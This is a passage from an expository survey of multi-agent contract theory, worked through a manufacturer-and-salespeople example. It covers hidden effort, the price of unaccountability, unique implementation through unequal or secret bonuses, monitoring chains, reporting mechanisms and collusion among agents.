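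If agents differ, the principal may also pass over the more productive one. In an example from the 2012 paper, effort costs each agent 1 and the project is worth 200. Agent 1 alone succeeds 95 percent of the time. Agents 2 and 3 each succeed 1 percent of the time alone but 99 percent of the time together. Agents 1 and 3 together succeed 99.01 percent of the time, so a principal who could observe effort would hire them. But agent 3 adds only about 4 percentage points to agent 1's chance of success, so agent 3 would need a bonus of almost 25. Agents 2 and 3 depend on each other, so a bonus of 1.02 is enough for each. The principal hires them and earns 196, compared with 189 from hiring agent 1 alone.

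A productive agent can be a poor choice if including that agent makes the others' effort matter less. Babaioff and colleagues prove that one agent always takes precedence over another if the first both contributes more to every group and raises everyone else's marginal effect more, but neither property alone guarantees this.

### The price of unaccountability

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan measure the damage from hidden effort by comparing welfare, which is the project's expected value minus the cost of all effort. Payments cancel out because they only move money between the principal and the agents. Let F(v) be the group that maximizes welfare and H(v) the group that the principal hires when effort is hidden. The price of unaccountability is the largest value, over all v > 0, of

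[t(F(v)) v − cost of effort in F(v)] / [t(H(v)) v − cost of effort in H(v)].

If the principal is indifferent between several groups, H(v) is the one with the lowest welfare. The price is 1 if hidden effort never causes a welfare loss, and it is always reached at a value of v where the best group changes, with either hidden or observable effort. The 2012 paper calls the same ratio the social price of unobservability and adds a second version that compares the principal's profits. This second version is never smaller than the first.

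When both tasks must succeed, the worst case in the running example is v = 9.4, where the manufacturer is indifferent between hiring both salespeople and hiring nobody. Welfare is 1.375 if both work and 0.375 if neither does, so the price is 3.67. For n identical agents whose tasks must all succeed, it is

(p1/p0)^(n−1) + 1 − p0/p1.

This grows without bound as the team gets larger or as p0 approaches zero. For ten salespeople, it is about 19,700.

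When one success is enough, the worst case is v = 6.6, where the manufacturer may hire nobody although both agents should work. Welfare is then 2.39 instead of 3.58, so the price is 1.50. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan showed that the price cannot exceed 2 for two agents under this rule when a working agent is as likely to succeed as a shirking agent is to fail. Jain and Parkes extended this bound to any number of agents and showed that no smaller bound holds. They also found that the price can be arbitrarily high under every other threshold rule.

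For decreasing returns in general, Babaioff and colleagues prove that neither version of the price exceeds 2n, and construct a project for which the profit version is at least n/2. For increasing returns, there is no bound. They conclude that a principal is more likely to invest in monitoring when efforts are complements, because hidden effort can then cost her nearly all of her profit.

This conclusion depends on measuring the loss as a ratio. When both tasks must succeed, the loss at v = 9.4 is 1.0, which equals the rent the two salespeople would have received. When one success is enough, the loss at v = 6.6 is slightly larger, at 1.19. The ratio is higher when both must succeed mainly because a project that needs two lucky successes is worth very little if nobody works. If a shirking salesperson succeeded only 1 percent of the time, that ratio would rise to 61, although the welfare loss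 at that point would be just 0.03.

A manufacturer considering a monitoring system should compare its cost with the money it would save. In the running example, observing effort gains her at most 1.0 per quarter when both tasks must succeed, but 8.5 when one success is enough and v is above 52.3. A system that costs 2 per quarter would never pay for itself on the first project, but would on the second whenever the order is worth more than about 12. The price of unaccountability identifies projects in which hidden effort can wipe out most of a small surplus, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on monitoring.

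### Letting agents shirk at random

If one salesperson's effort makes the other's less useful, the manufacturer might gain by having each of them work only some of the time. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent works with a fixed probability and otherwise shirks. If the principal can observe effort, she gains nothing from this randomness, because it only gives her an average of what she could get from definite choices. If effort is hidden, however, randomness can reduce the bonuses.

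In *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan give an example in which a project succeeds if either of two agents succeeds. An agent succeeds with probability 0.91 when working and 0.09 when shirking, effort costs 1, and the project is worth 348. If both agents always work, the project succeeds 99.2 percent of the time, but each agent's effort is nearly redundant, and the two bonuses total 27.1. If each works with probability 0.92, the success rate falls only to 97.6 percent. Each agent's effort now matters more because the other might be shirking, so the bonuses total only 15.7. The principal's expected profit rises 1.9 percent, from 318.3 to 324.3.

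The largest gain found for identical agents under this rule was 2.3 percent. In the running example, mixing brings no gain. Mixing never helps when returns are increasing, because an agent's effort then matters most when everyone else is certain to work.

Mixed equilibria are also fragile. An agent randomizes only if working and shirking pay equally well, so adding a cent to the bonus as a safety margin destroys the equilibrium, whereas in a pure equilibrium it strengthens the incentive to work. The agents could also do better by all agreeing to work for certain, because they would then earn the bonuses more often.

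Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan proved that with two agents, mixing can at most double the principal's profit, and conjectured that some constant limits the gain for any number of agents. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, proved this for projects with decreasing returns. Their bound also covers correlated choices, which can arise when the principal privately advises each agent whether to work or when agents learn from experience. For projects that combine substitutes and complements in more complicated ways, they show that the gain from mixing has no limit, even with four agents. Feldman's survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) credits the early papers on combinatorial agency with pioneering the computational study of contracts. Most of that research has considered only pure equilibria, in which no agent mixes.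 For projects with decreasing returns, the new bound means that this restriction reduces the principal's profit by at most a constant factor.

### When free effort is expensive

The principal can sometimes gain by refusing free help. In *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan consider a project that succeeds if either of two agents succeeds at their task. An agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if they work and 0.2 if they shirk. Effort costs an agent 1, and a successful project is worth 4 to the principal. She wants to hire only one agent, but the other, who gets no bonus and makes no effort, may still succeed by luck. She can either let the unpaid agent take part or remove them, which makes their task certain to fail.

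| | Unpaid agent takes part | Unpaid agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the hired agent works | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Chance of success if the hired agent shirks | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Bonus for the hired agent | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Expected pay | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Principal's expected profit | 1.61 | 1.87 |

Removing the unpaid agent lowers the chance of success by 0.04, which costs the principal 0.16. But the hired agent can no longer hope that the other agent will make the project succeed, so expected pay falls by 0.42. If the principal could observe effort, she would pay the hired agent 1 with or without the unpaid agent, and would always keep the unpaid agent.

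With these probabilities, removal is worthwhile only if the project is worth between about 3.0 and 10.4. For more valuable projects, the extra chance of success is worth more than the saving in pay. In the running example the range is narrower, from 6.25 to 7.8. If the order is worth 7, the manufacturer makes 2.70 by hiring one salesperson and keeping the other away from the customer, 2.64 by hiring one and letting the other approach the customer, and 2.52 by hiring neither.

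She also has to convince the hired salesperson that she won't use the second one. Once she has set the lower bonus, she would like to bring the second salesperson back secretly, since any extra chance of an order is then free. A salesperson who expects this will not work for the lower bonus.

With increasing returns, the principal has no reason to turn down an extra contribution that an agent can make at no cost. The contribution makes the project more likely to succeed and makes everyone else's effort matter more, so she can pay smaller bonuses for a better chance of success. When both tasks must succeed, removing an agent guarantees failure.

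Only rules that require every relevant task to succeed for the project to succeed are safe in this sense for all success probabilities. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan prove this by showing that any other rule contains a case in which one success out of two is enough. For example, if two of three offices must agree and one is sure to, then agreement from either of the other two is enough. In such a case, the principal would want to remove somebody for some success probabilities.

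The same reasoning can apply to how a firm organizes its teams. In one example, a product needs a part A and a part B, two workers can make each part, and the success probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2. The firm can pool its workers, so that any good A fits any good B, or it can form two separate teams, each with one worker of each kind, and succeed only if at least one team makes both parts well. Pooling seems better because the firm can still use a good A and a good B that would have come from different teams.

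But in the pooled firm, workers who make the same part are substitutes for each other. To get all four to work, the firm would have to offer bonuses totaling 34.7, compared with 23.1 in separate teams, where each worker depends on a particular partner. If the product is worth 110, the pooled firm does best by hiring only one worker for each part, which earns it about 74. With separate teams and all four working, the firm earns 75.6, even though it throws away some good parts.

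## Contracts that leave effort as the only equilibrium

When both of a customer's offices have to agree, the manufacturer can get both salespeople to work for 3.0, but only if they settle on the equilibrium she wants. The next table gives their expected payoffs at a bonus of 4.17 each, with the first salesperson's payoff listed first.

| Collective pay | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
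| First works | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50, 0.50 |
| First shirks | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.17, 0.17 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. It is an equilibrium for both salespeople to work, but also for both to shirk, and the slightest doubt that the other will work is enough to make a salesperson shirk.

A larger bonus leaves room for doubt. If an agent believes that the other will work with probability q, working raises the chance of an order by 0.4(0.2 + 0.4q). The bonus therefore has to be at least

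b(q) = 1/[0.4(0.2 + 0.4q)].

This is 4.17 for an agent who is certain the other will work, 5 for one who thinks it 75 percent likely, 6.25 for one who thinks it 50 percent likely, and 12.5 for one who is certain the other will shirk. Agents may grow more confident in each other with experience, but Fleckinger and colleagues cite a 1987 argument by Bentley MacLeod that workers who often change employers have little chance to learn what to expect of each other, which makes collective pay less effective.

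If the manufacturer can see individual results, she can use relative pay, which creates a different game.

| Relative pay | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.50 |
| First shirks | 0.50, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both salespeople would be better off if they both shirked, but working is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than shirking and sometimes better. At a bonus of exactly 6.25, there are also equilibria in which only one of them works, but a slightly larger bonus removes these. Doubts about whether a colleague will work are therefore a problem under collective pay but not under relative pay.

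### Unequal bonuses for identical agents

A manufacturer who sees only whether the customer places an order cannot use relative pay. She could offer each salesperson a bonus of 12.5, so that each would work whatever the other did, but this would cost her 9.0. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) presents a cheaper solution, which Winter first published in 2004. The manufacturer offers 12.5 to only one salesperson. The other can see this offer and conclude that their colleague will work, so a bonus of 4.17 is enough to make them work too. With a cent added to each bonus, both working is the only equilibrium.

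The total cost is 0.36 × (12.5 + 4.17) = 6.0, twice as much as before. The higher-paid salesperson keeps a rent of 3.5 and the other a rent of 0.5, although their work is equally difficult and important. The manufacturer gains nothing by treating them equally, and it doesn't matter to her who gets the larger bonus.

With two agents, unique implementation adds c p1/p0 to the cost. Unlike the ordinary rent, this amount grows as shirking agents become less likely to succeed, because an agent who expects the other to shirk then has less chance of earning the bonus and needs a larger one to work. If a shirking salesperson succeeded 5 percent of the time, the ordinary rents would total 0.18, but the extra cost would be 12.

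For n agents, the principal announces a ranking. The agent at rank k receives just enough to work if everyone ranked above them works and everyone below shirks:

b_k = c/[t(k) − t(k−1)],

where t(k) is the chance of success if k agents work. With three salespeople whose tasks must all succeed, the bonuses are 62.5, 20.8 and 6.9. The total cost is 19.5, compared with 4.5 under partial implementation. Each step up in rank triples an agent's expected pay, because a working agent is three times as likely to succeed as a shirking one.

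The cheapest contract pays every agent a different amount if and only if each additional agent who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before. It can pay everyone equally only if the last agent to start working adds no more than any earlier one.

If agents differ slightly, the ranking is no longer arbitrary, but the differences in pay remain large. In one of Winter's examples, a working agent always succeeds, a shirking agent succeeds half the time, and effort costs three agents 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest contract pays them bonuses of about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the agent with the lowest cost.

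In *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards*, Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye (2022) find that when agents have complementary tasks, the best contract is more unequal for agents who are both inequality-averse and altruistic than for selfish ones.

The principal can also avoid the coordination problem by giving all the tasks to one agent. If one salesperson could cover both cities for twice the effort, a bonus of 6.25 would be enough. The manufacturer would pay 2.25 on average, which is less than she pays two salespeople even under partial implementation.

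### What better information is worth

How much the manufacturer must pay to rule out the bad equilibrium depends on what it can observe. The next table gives the total expected pay for two salespeople when both work.

| What the principal sees | Partial implementation | Unique implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order, when both offices must agree | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Only the order, when one office is enough | 10.5 | 10.5 |
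| How many offices agreed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Which offices agreed | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If she can see which offices agreed, she can use independent pay. When both offices must agree, seeing individual results is worth nothing to her under partial implementation but 3.0 under unique implementation. If she only learns how many offices agreed, she can pay one salesperson 2.5 for each office that agrees, whoever persuaded it. That salesperson works whether or not the other does, and costs her 3.0 on average. The other then needs only the usual 4.17 when both offices agree, which costs her 1.5 on average.

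When one office is enough, making effort the only equilibrium costs almost nothing extra, because a bonus one cent above 6.25 makes effort a dominant strategy. Free-riding therefore makes incentives expensive in teams whose efforts are substitutes, while teams whose efforts are complements can easily fail to coordinate on effort.

The principal may be able to measure the performance of small groups even if she can't measure individuals. In *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021), she divides the agents into groups and receives one signal of each group's joint performance. Suppose the manufacturer has four salespeople and learns, for each group, whether all its members succeeded.

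| Groups | Partial implementation | Unique implementation |
|---|---|---|
| One group of four | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| A group of three and a single agent | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Two pairs | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Four single agents | 6.0 | 6.0 |

*Monitoring Teams* proves that the principal has no use for the extra signals under partial implementation, but wants as many equal-sized groups as she can monitor under unique implementation. Equal sizes are better because the cost of a group rises steeply with its size. The paper also finds that each group should mix agents with high and low effort costs.

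It is less clear whether monitoring is more valuable for complements or for substitutes. Gershkov and Winter (2014) find in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams* that a principal monitors complements more closely. In the running example, however, individual results are worth more with substitutes (7.5) than with complements (3.0). The order would reverse if a shirking agent succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, because the coordination problem would then cost more than free-riding.

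### Secret ranks

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that Winter's unequal bonuses are optimal only if agents know one another's contracts. Suppose the manufacturer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to offer the first salesperson 12.5 or 4.17, and the second salesperson knows only the odds. The first salesperson is certain to work for 12.5, so the second can be at least 50 percent confident that the first will work, and is therefore willing to work for 6.25. Knowing this, the first salesperson works even for 4.17. The total cost falls from 6.0 to 5.25.

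The manufacturer can do better by basing the bonuses on random numbers and telling each salesperson only their own number. She draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, gives it to one salesperson and gives the next higher number to the other, tossing a coin to decide who gets which. Number 1 comes with a bonus of 12.5, number 11 with 4.17, and every other number with 6.25.

A salesperson with number 1 works regardless of what the other does. One with number 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and so works with probability at least one half. At those odds the bonus of 6.25 is enough to make number 2 work as well. The same reasoning applies to number 3, and so on up to 11. The scheme costs 4.65, and as the range of numbers grows, the cost approaches 4.5 and nearly everyone receives 6.25.

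Secrecy saves money because the bonus an agent needs rises faster and faster as their confidence that others will work falls. Moving the highly paid salesperson's confidence from zero to even odds lowers their bonus by 6.25, while moving the other's from certainty to even odds raises theirs by only 2.08. In the best secret scheme for n identical agents, each thinks every rank is equally likely and receives a bonus of nc/[t(n) − t(0)]. When all tasks must succeed, the total costs are as follows:

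| Number of agents | Partial implementation | Unique, secret ranks | Unique, public ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 100 | 44,286 |

With secret contracts, paying identical agents unequally costs the principal more than paying them equally. If agents differ moderately, the one with the higher effort cost gets the larger bonus, but the other's bonus is larger relative to their effort cost. The principal makes the ranking public only if the difference is large. In the running example, one salesperson's effort cost would have to be at least nine times the other's.

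The scheme fails if the salespeople can show each other their contracts. Each can then take the other's refusal as a sign of a low bonus, so in one equilibrium both disclose and the manufacturer is no better off than with public contracts. Halac and coauthors suggest that this may help explain why many firms discourage employees from discussing pay. Secrecy lowers the rent of the salesperson who would have ranked first under public contracts from 3.5 to 1.25 and raises the other's from 0.5 to 1.25.

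Even more secrecy would remove nearly all of the extra cost. Suppose each salesperson has a 10 percent chance of getting a guaranteed contract with a bonus of 12.5. A salesperson without one gets 41.67 for an order if their colleague has a guaranteed contract and nothing otherwise, but doesn't know which applies. The guaranteed contract always induces effort. The other contract pays only when the colleague has a guaranteed contract and is therefore working, so it induces effort too. The total cost is 3.6, and it approaches 3.0 as guaranteed contracts become rarer. But the agents have to accept contracts without knowing their own terms, which Halac and colleagues think may be unrealistic.

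Secrecy can also make pay less equal. In Gan and Li (2026), *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, the uncertainty is about what outside employers believe. Suppose effort helps talented workers more than others, and success without effort is pure luck. Success then improves a worker's reputation only if employers expect the worker to have made an effort. If that improvement is worth 1, a bonus of 1.5 is enough in the running example when employers expect effort, but 2.5 is necessary when they don't.

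To make effort the only equilibrium, a firm does best to offer identical workers different confidential bonuses, spread between these two amounts. The workers with high bonuses work in any case. Outside employers know this and give more credit for success, which motivates the workers with lower bonuses. If those employers could see each worker's contract, the firm would pay everyone 2.5.

### A chain of evaluators

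In research and engineering, the principal often can't tell whether a task has succeeded. People who work on similar problems can judge this best, but they have to do their own work before they can judge anyone else's. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies who should evaluate whom.

Suppose a lead scientist wants to know at which temperatures a material has a certain property. The model represents the temperatures as points from 0 to 1, with a yes-or-no answer at each. The scientist knows the answer at 0, which stands for her own expertise. An agent who works learns and reports the answer at their assigned point, while an agent who shirks submits a report that contains no information.

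Nearby points usually have the same answer. At distance d, two answers agree with probability

½ + ½e^(−λd),

where a higher λ means that the answer tends to change more often along the line. The scientist can therefore pay an agent for agreeing with an evaluator who knows the answer nearby. A shirking agent agrees with the evaluator half the time, so the smallest bonus that induces effort is 2c e^(λd). The expected payment is c(1 + e^(λd)). Even when the evaluator knows the answer at exactly the same point, this is 2c, because a shirking agent can still be lucky.

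The scientist wants effort to be the only outcome left after agents repeatedly rule out choices that are certain to be worse. Some agent must then be willing to work even if all the others shirk, so the scientist can use only their own knowledge to discipline that agent. Once that agent is sure to work, the scientist can use that agent's report to evaluate a second agent, and so on. Evaluation can therefore run in only one direction. If an agent's pay also depended on reports from agents later in the order, the scientist could save money by instead paying the lowest amount that those reports could produce.

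The next table compares several arrangements for two agents at 0.4 and 0.8, with λ and c both equal to 1.

| Who evaluates whom | Pay at 0.4 | Pay at 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal evaluates both agents | 2.49 | 3.23 | 5.72 |
| The principal evaluates the far agent, then both evaluate the near agent | 2.08 | 3.23 | 5.31 |
| The principal evaluates the near agent, who evaluates the far agent | 2.49 | 2.49 | 4.98 |
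| As in the previous row, but the far agent also helps evaluate the near agent | 2.08 | 2.49 | 4.57 |

The chain in the third row is the cheapest arrangement that leaves effort as the only outcome. The necessary payment rises faster and faster with distance, so two short links cost less than one short and one long link. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, the best arrangement is a chain in which each agent evaluates the next one further from the principal.

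The last arrangement is cheaper because it uses more information. The scientist pays the near agent only if that agent's report matches both the scientist's knowledge and the far agent's report. But each agent's incentive now depends on the other's effort, and it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk. If the far agent shirked, the near agent's bonus would have to double, from 2.98 to 5.97. The chain avoids this by ignoring a report that is informative about the near agent's work, even though the scientist should use that report according to the informativeness principle.

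The cost of evaluation also affects which problems the team studies. If effort were observable, the scientist would spread n agents evenly, 2/(2n + 1) apart, to learn as much as possible about the whole range. When she has to rely on a chain, she still spaces them evenly, but closer together and closer to her own expertise. With four agents, λ = 1, an effort cost of 0.1 and a loss of 1 if she is wrong over the whole range, the spacing shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16. The furthest agent moves from 0.89 to 0.63, so the scientist learns less about the problems least familiar to her.

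A larger team reaches further, and its members work closer together, which lowers each member's expected pay. But if effort costs more than about 0.32, the scientist assigns everyone to the point where she already knows the answer. In practice she would presumably hire nobody, but the model requires her to employ the whole team.

This tendency toward the familiar comes from requiring a single equilibrium. Under partial implementation with an effort cost of 0.02, the three agents nearest the scientist are further from her than they would be if effort were observable. At a cost of 0.5, the four agents form two pairs, at about 0.4 and 0.8, and the members of each pair check each other.

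Confidential assignments can remove most of the distortion. Suppose the scientist usually sends one agent to 0.4 and the other to 0.8, and pays them nothing. One time in ten, she secretly sends both to the same point, choosing 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The agent who was moved knows this and works for a bonus based on the scientist's own knowledge. The agent at their usual point doesn't know whether the colleague is there too, but earns a bonus of 40 if the colleague is there and the two agree. A 5 percent chance of such a check is enough to make that agent work every time.

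With λ and c again equal to 1, the total expected payment is 4.29, compared with 4.98 for the chain, and the agents are where the scientist learns most 90% of the time. As the checks become rarer and the bonuses larger, the cost approaches 4. Ichihashi and colleagues note that this may be impractical if agents dislike risk, if the principal can't afford huge bonuses, or if agents who share a laboratory can see what the others are doing. They also assume that agents do not bribe their evaluators.

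### When certainty is worth its price

Unique implementation rules out any second equilibrium, however unlikely, but whether this is worth the extra cost depends on how likely the bad equilibrium is and how much damage it would do. Under the cheap contract with two bonuses of 4.17, the manufacturer earns 0.36v − 3 if both salespeople work and 0.04v − 0.33 if both shirk, where v is the value of the order. Winter's contract costs 3.0 more. If v is 30, it is worthwhile only if the probability that both would otherwise shirk exceeds 43 percent. If v is 100, the threshold is about 10 percent.

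Requiring effort to be the only equilibrium seems too cautious for colleagues who know each other well. Winter shows that the small, equal bonuses are enough if agents can coordinate, meaning that no group of them would stay in an equilibrium if all its members could do better by changing their actions together. The two salespeople might be able to coordinate just by talking to each other.

But a promise to work isn't very convincing in this game. A salesperson who plans to shirk also has good reason to make that promise, because their own payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.50 if the other salesperson works. Strangers in different cities, or employees who have seen earlier projects fail, may have good reason to doubt each other.

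The manufacturer can also pay for partial protection against shirking. Two public bonuses of 5 cost 3.6 in total and induce effort as long as each salesperson is at least 75 percent confident that the other will work. Two public bonuses of 6.25 cost 4.5, as much as the best secret scheme, and require only 50 percent confidence. Both may still shirk in equilibrium, but only if each is fairly sure that the other will. Many employers may prefer this to a secret lottery over ranks, because it treats identical people equally and still works if they compare contracts. If individual results are available, the manufacturer can avoid this compromise by using independent pay.

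## Agents who can watch one another

Independent pay leaves each salesperson a rent of 0.5 and does not use what the salespeople know about each other. People who share an office or a customer often know who is working. Depending on how they use that knowledge, the manufacturer may be able to cut the rent to zero, or may lose the savings she expected from relative pay.

### Asking each agent about the other

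Suppose each salesperson sees whether the other works. The manufacturer can't see this, but she can ask them after they have chosen their effort and before the results are in. *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* (Ma 1988) proved that she can then achieve the first best as the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. Fleckinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mechanism.

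A salesperson whose colleague says they shirked gets nothing. One whose colleague says they worked gets about 1, whatever their own result. The exact amount depends on what they said about the colleague and on whether the colleague succeeded:

| Report about the other | Other succeeds | Other fails | Average if the other worked | Average if the other shirked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worked" | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
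| "Shirked" | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An honest report pays 1.00 on average and a lie pays 0.80, so both salespeople tell the truth. A shirker therefore earns nothing, and a worker earns exactly the cost of the effort, so the rent is zero. No payment is negative. The manufacturer uses a salesperson's result only to check the colleague's report, so it doesn't affect that salesperson's own pay.

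An agent who reports "worked" receives c + (1 − p1)ε if the other succeeds and c − p1 ε if the other fails. An agent who reports "shirked" receives c − (1 − p0)ε if the other succeeds and c + p0 ε if the other fails. Lying lowers the agent's expected pay by (p1 − p0)ε. The table uses ε = 0.5.

However, the salespeople could both shirk and each say that the other worked, collecting 0.80 each for doing nothing. Either could gain another 0.20 by telling the truth, which would leave the colleague with nothing, so they won't keep to the lie unless they can enforce it. An agreement that whoever tells the truth pays the other 0.30 would be enough. The manufacturer can't fix this by raising ε. Since payments cannot be negative, ε can be at most 1.25, and even then a joint lie brings each salesperson 0.50. Fleckinger and colleagues mention Kristy Towry's argument that such collusion may justify firms'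 reluctance to base pay on what colleagues say about each other.

Another complaint is that many reporting schemes are too complicated for us to learn much from them about real firms. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, notes that some let agents choose from infinitely many messages and rely on situations where no best reply exists. He presents a simpler scheme, developed with Anil Arya, in which agents report only on themselves and don't need to see each other's effort.

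The scheme is useful where the cheapest contract has a bad equilibrium. With gamma = −0.04, for example, collective pay costs 1.33 per agent, but both salespeople may shirk. Suppose each forecasts their own result and earns a few cents for being right. A salesperson who has worked forecasts success and one who has shirked forecasts failure, so the forecast reveals who shirked. Each salesperson stays on the collective bonus of just over 4.17 if the colleague forecasts success, but moves to an independent bonus of just over 2.5 if the colleague forecasts failure. Working is then better than shirking in either case, and the cost stays close to 1.33. This scheme isn't safe from binding deals either. A salesperson keeps 0.50 instead of 0.33 when the colleague forecasts failure, so the two could agree to both forecast failure.

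### Side payments when effort is hidden

Now suppose the salespeople can't see each other's effort but can promise each other money depending on the results. Fleckinger and colleagues show that these side deals never help the principal. If a side deal made the salespeople willing to work for less, she could have written the resulting payments into their contracts herself. The possibility of side deals only limits which contracts she can use.

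Relative pay is especially vulnerable to collusion. With gamma = 0.04 and a bonus of 6.25 for succeeding alone, each salesperson's payoff is 0.25 if both work and 0.75 if both shirk. But if both plan to shirk, either can get 1.75 by secretly working. They can remove this temptation by agreeing that anyone who succeeds alone will give 2.5 of the bonus to the other. A salesperson who secretly works succeeds alone, and so pays the other, much more often. This lowers the payoff from working to 0.75, the same as from shirking, so both can shirk.

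To make shirking together unattractive, the manufacturer needs a bonus w large enough that

0.20w − 1 ≥ 0.12w,

since a given salesperson succeeds alone in 20 percent of quarters if both work and 12 percent if both shirk. The bonus has to double to 12.5, and the rent rises from 0.25 to 1.5, three times the rent under independent pay. The general formula is c/[(1 − p1 − p0)(p1 − p0)], so no bonus is large enough if p1 and p0 add up to 1 or more.

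A bonus as high as 12.5 stops the agents from both shirking, but they can still gain by agreeing that only one will work. Exactly one of them then succeeds in 48 percent of quarters, compared with 40 percent when both work, and the pair keeps 5.0 after the cost of effort instead of 3.0. If the worker pays the shirker 4.5 whenever the worker alone succeeds, each keeps about 2.5 and neither gains by changing their effort. Raising the bonus makes this arrangement more profitable, so a manufacturer who suspects side payments should give up relative pay and accept the rent of 0.5 under independent pay.

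When the agents' luck is negatively correlated, the collective-pay contract does not need to change if they can watch one another. At gamma = −0.04 and a bonus of 4.17, the pair keeps 0.67 if both work and nothing if both shirk, so they have no reason to agree to shirk.

Risk-averse agents can also trade to insure each other. In the earlier example with square-root satisfaction, independent pay gave 9 for success and 0.25 for failure. If the salespeople agree to split the total equally whenever only one succeeds, shirking becomes the better choice for both, and each gets 1.13 units of satisfaction instead of 1.00. To prevent this, the principal has to pay both agents the same amount when only one succeeds. The cheapest such contract costs 7.44 per agent instead of 5.50.

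Agents may also coordinate without a deal. Glover considers a principal who gets an early warning when both agents are about to fail and steps in to rescue both projects. In the running example, the independent bonus would have to rise to 4.17, because shirkers might collect it after a rescue. Each salesperson would then keep 2.17 if both worked and 3.50 if both shirked, and both shirking would be an equilibrium. Relative pay solves this problem because it rewards an agent only for succeeding alone, and a rescue makes both agents succeed. The relative bonus stays at 6.25 and the rent at 0.5, provided the agents can't make side payments.

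### Agents who can bind each other to work

The result changes if the salespeople can see each other's effort and make binding agreements about it. The manufacturer then effectively faces one agent with two tasks. Let W be the bonus she pays the pair if both succeed. They will both work if this is better for the pair than both shirking and better than having only one of them work:

0.36W − 2 ≥ 0.04W, and 0.36W − 2 ≥ 0.12W − 1.

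The first condition requires W ≥ 6.25 and the second only W ≥ 4.17. Each salesperson therefore gets 3.125 for joint success, or 1.125 on average, and keeps a rent of 0.125. This is a quarter of the rent under independent pay, even though the tasks are unrelated. In general, cooperation multiplies the rent under independent pay by p0/(p1 + p0).

The pair costs less because its members take account of each other's pay. If two separate agents are each offered 3.125 for joint success, an agent who shirks while the other works saves 1 and loses only 0.75 in expected pay, so they shirk. Their colleague also loses 0.75. A united pair counts both losses, which total 1.5, and won't let one member shirk. Both could still shirk together, but joint success would then occur only 4 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when only one shirks. The pair can therefore earn little without effort, and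 the manufacturer has to leave it little rent.

Paying for joint success also gives the principal the most incentive per dollar. Each dollar of expected pay provides 0.89 units of incentive against joint shirking if she pays when both agents succeed, but only 0.33 if she pays when exactly one does. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that the principal prefers collective pay for two agents who coordinate their effort to independent pay for two who act separately. She would do better still if the agents saw each other's effort and reported it honestly, but agents who can agree on effort can also agree on what to report.

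Mutual insurance now benefits the manufacturer too. Under independent pay, the risk-averse salespeople receive 9.25 between them when only one succeeds. If they share the money, a total of 6.13 gives each as much satisfaction as an even chance of 9 or 0.25. The manufacturer can keep the difference, which lowers her cost per salesperson from 5.50 to 4.75. When the salespeople couldn't see each other's effort, sharing raised the cost to 7.44 because it removed their reason to work without providing another.

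Cooperation saves the manufacturer even more when free-riding is expensive. If she sees only whether the customer orders, and one office is enough for an order, two separate salespeople cost her 10.5 and a united pair costs her 5.25. The pair is mainly tempted to let only one of them work, because the second adds only 0.16 to the chance of an order.

### Cooperation through repeated contact

Colleagues rarely sign contracts about how hard they will work, but they can respond to the effort they see. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies agents who work together indefinitely and observe each other's effort. The principal sets one contract at the start and never changes it.

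Suppose she pays each salesperson b for joint success. Both work until one shirks, and from then on both shirk. Let δ again be the discount factor. Expressed as an average per quarter, a salesperson is willing to work if

(p1² + gamma)b − c ≥ (1 − δ)(p1p0 + gamma)b + δ(p0² + gamma)b.

The left side is the payoff from working every quarter. The first term on the right is what a shirker earns while the colleague still works, and the second is what they earn once the colleague has stopped. The terms in gamma cancel, and the rest simplifies to

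b ≥ c/[(p1 + δp0)(p1 − p0)].

If the salespeople care only about this quarter, δ is 0 and the bonus is the usual 4.17. The bonus falls to 3.21 at δ = 0.9, which leaves a rent of 0.15 when γ is 0. As δ approaches 1, the bonus approaches 3.125, so very patient agents cost no more than agents with binding agreements.

The threat to stop working is credible in the sense that a salesperson whose colleague shirks does better to shirk too. The punishment is rather mild, however. At δ = 0.9, a salesperson who cheats gets 0.38 instead of 0.15 in the first quarter, then 0.13 in each later quarter. The colleague also loses by carrying out the punishment, which makes Glover somewhat uneasy about this kind of argument. If agents can settle on the best equilibrium before somebody cheats, it isn't obvious why they would settle on a worse one afterwards. He replies that real people might well behave differently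 once a colleague has let them down.

Repetition brings no such saving under relative pay. The worst thing a colleague can do to a shirker is to work, and the colleague was already working. The bonus therefore stays at 6.25, and collective pay leaves the smaller rent if

gamma ≤ p1(1 − p1) × δp0/(1 + δp0).

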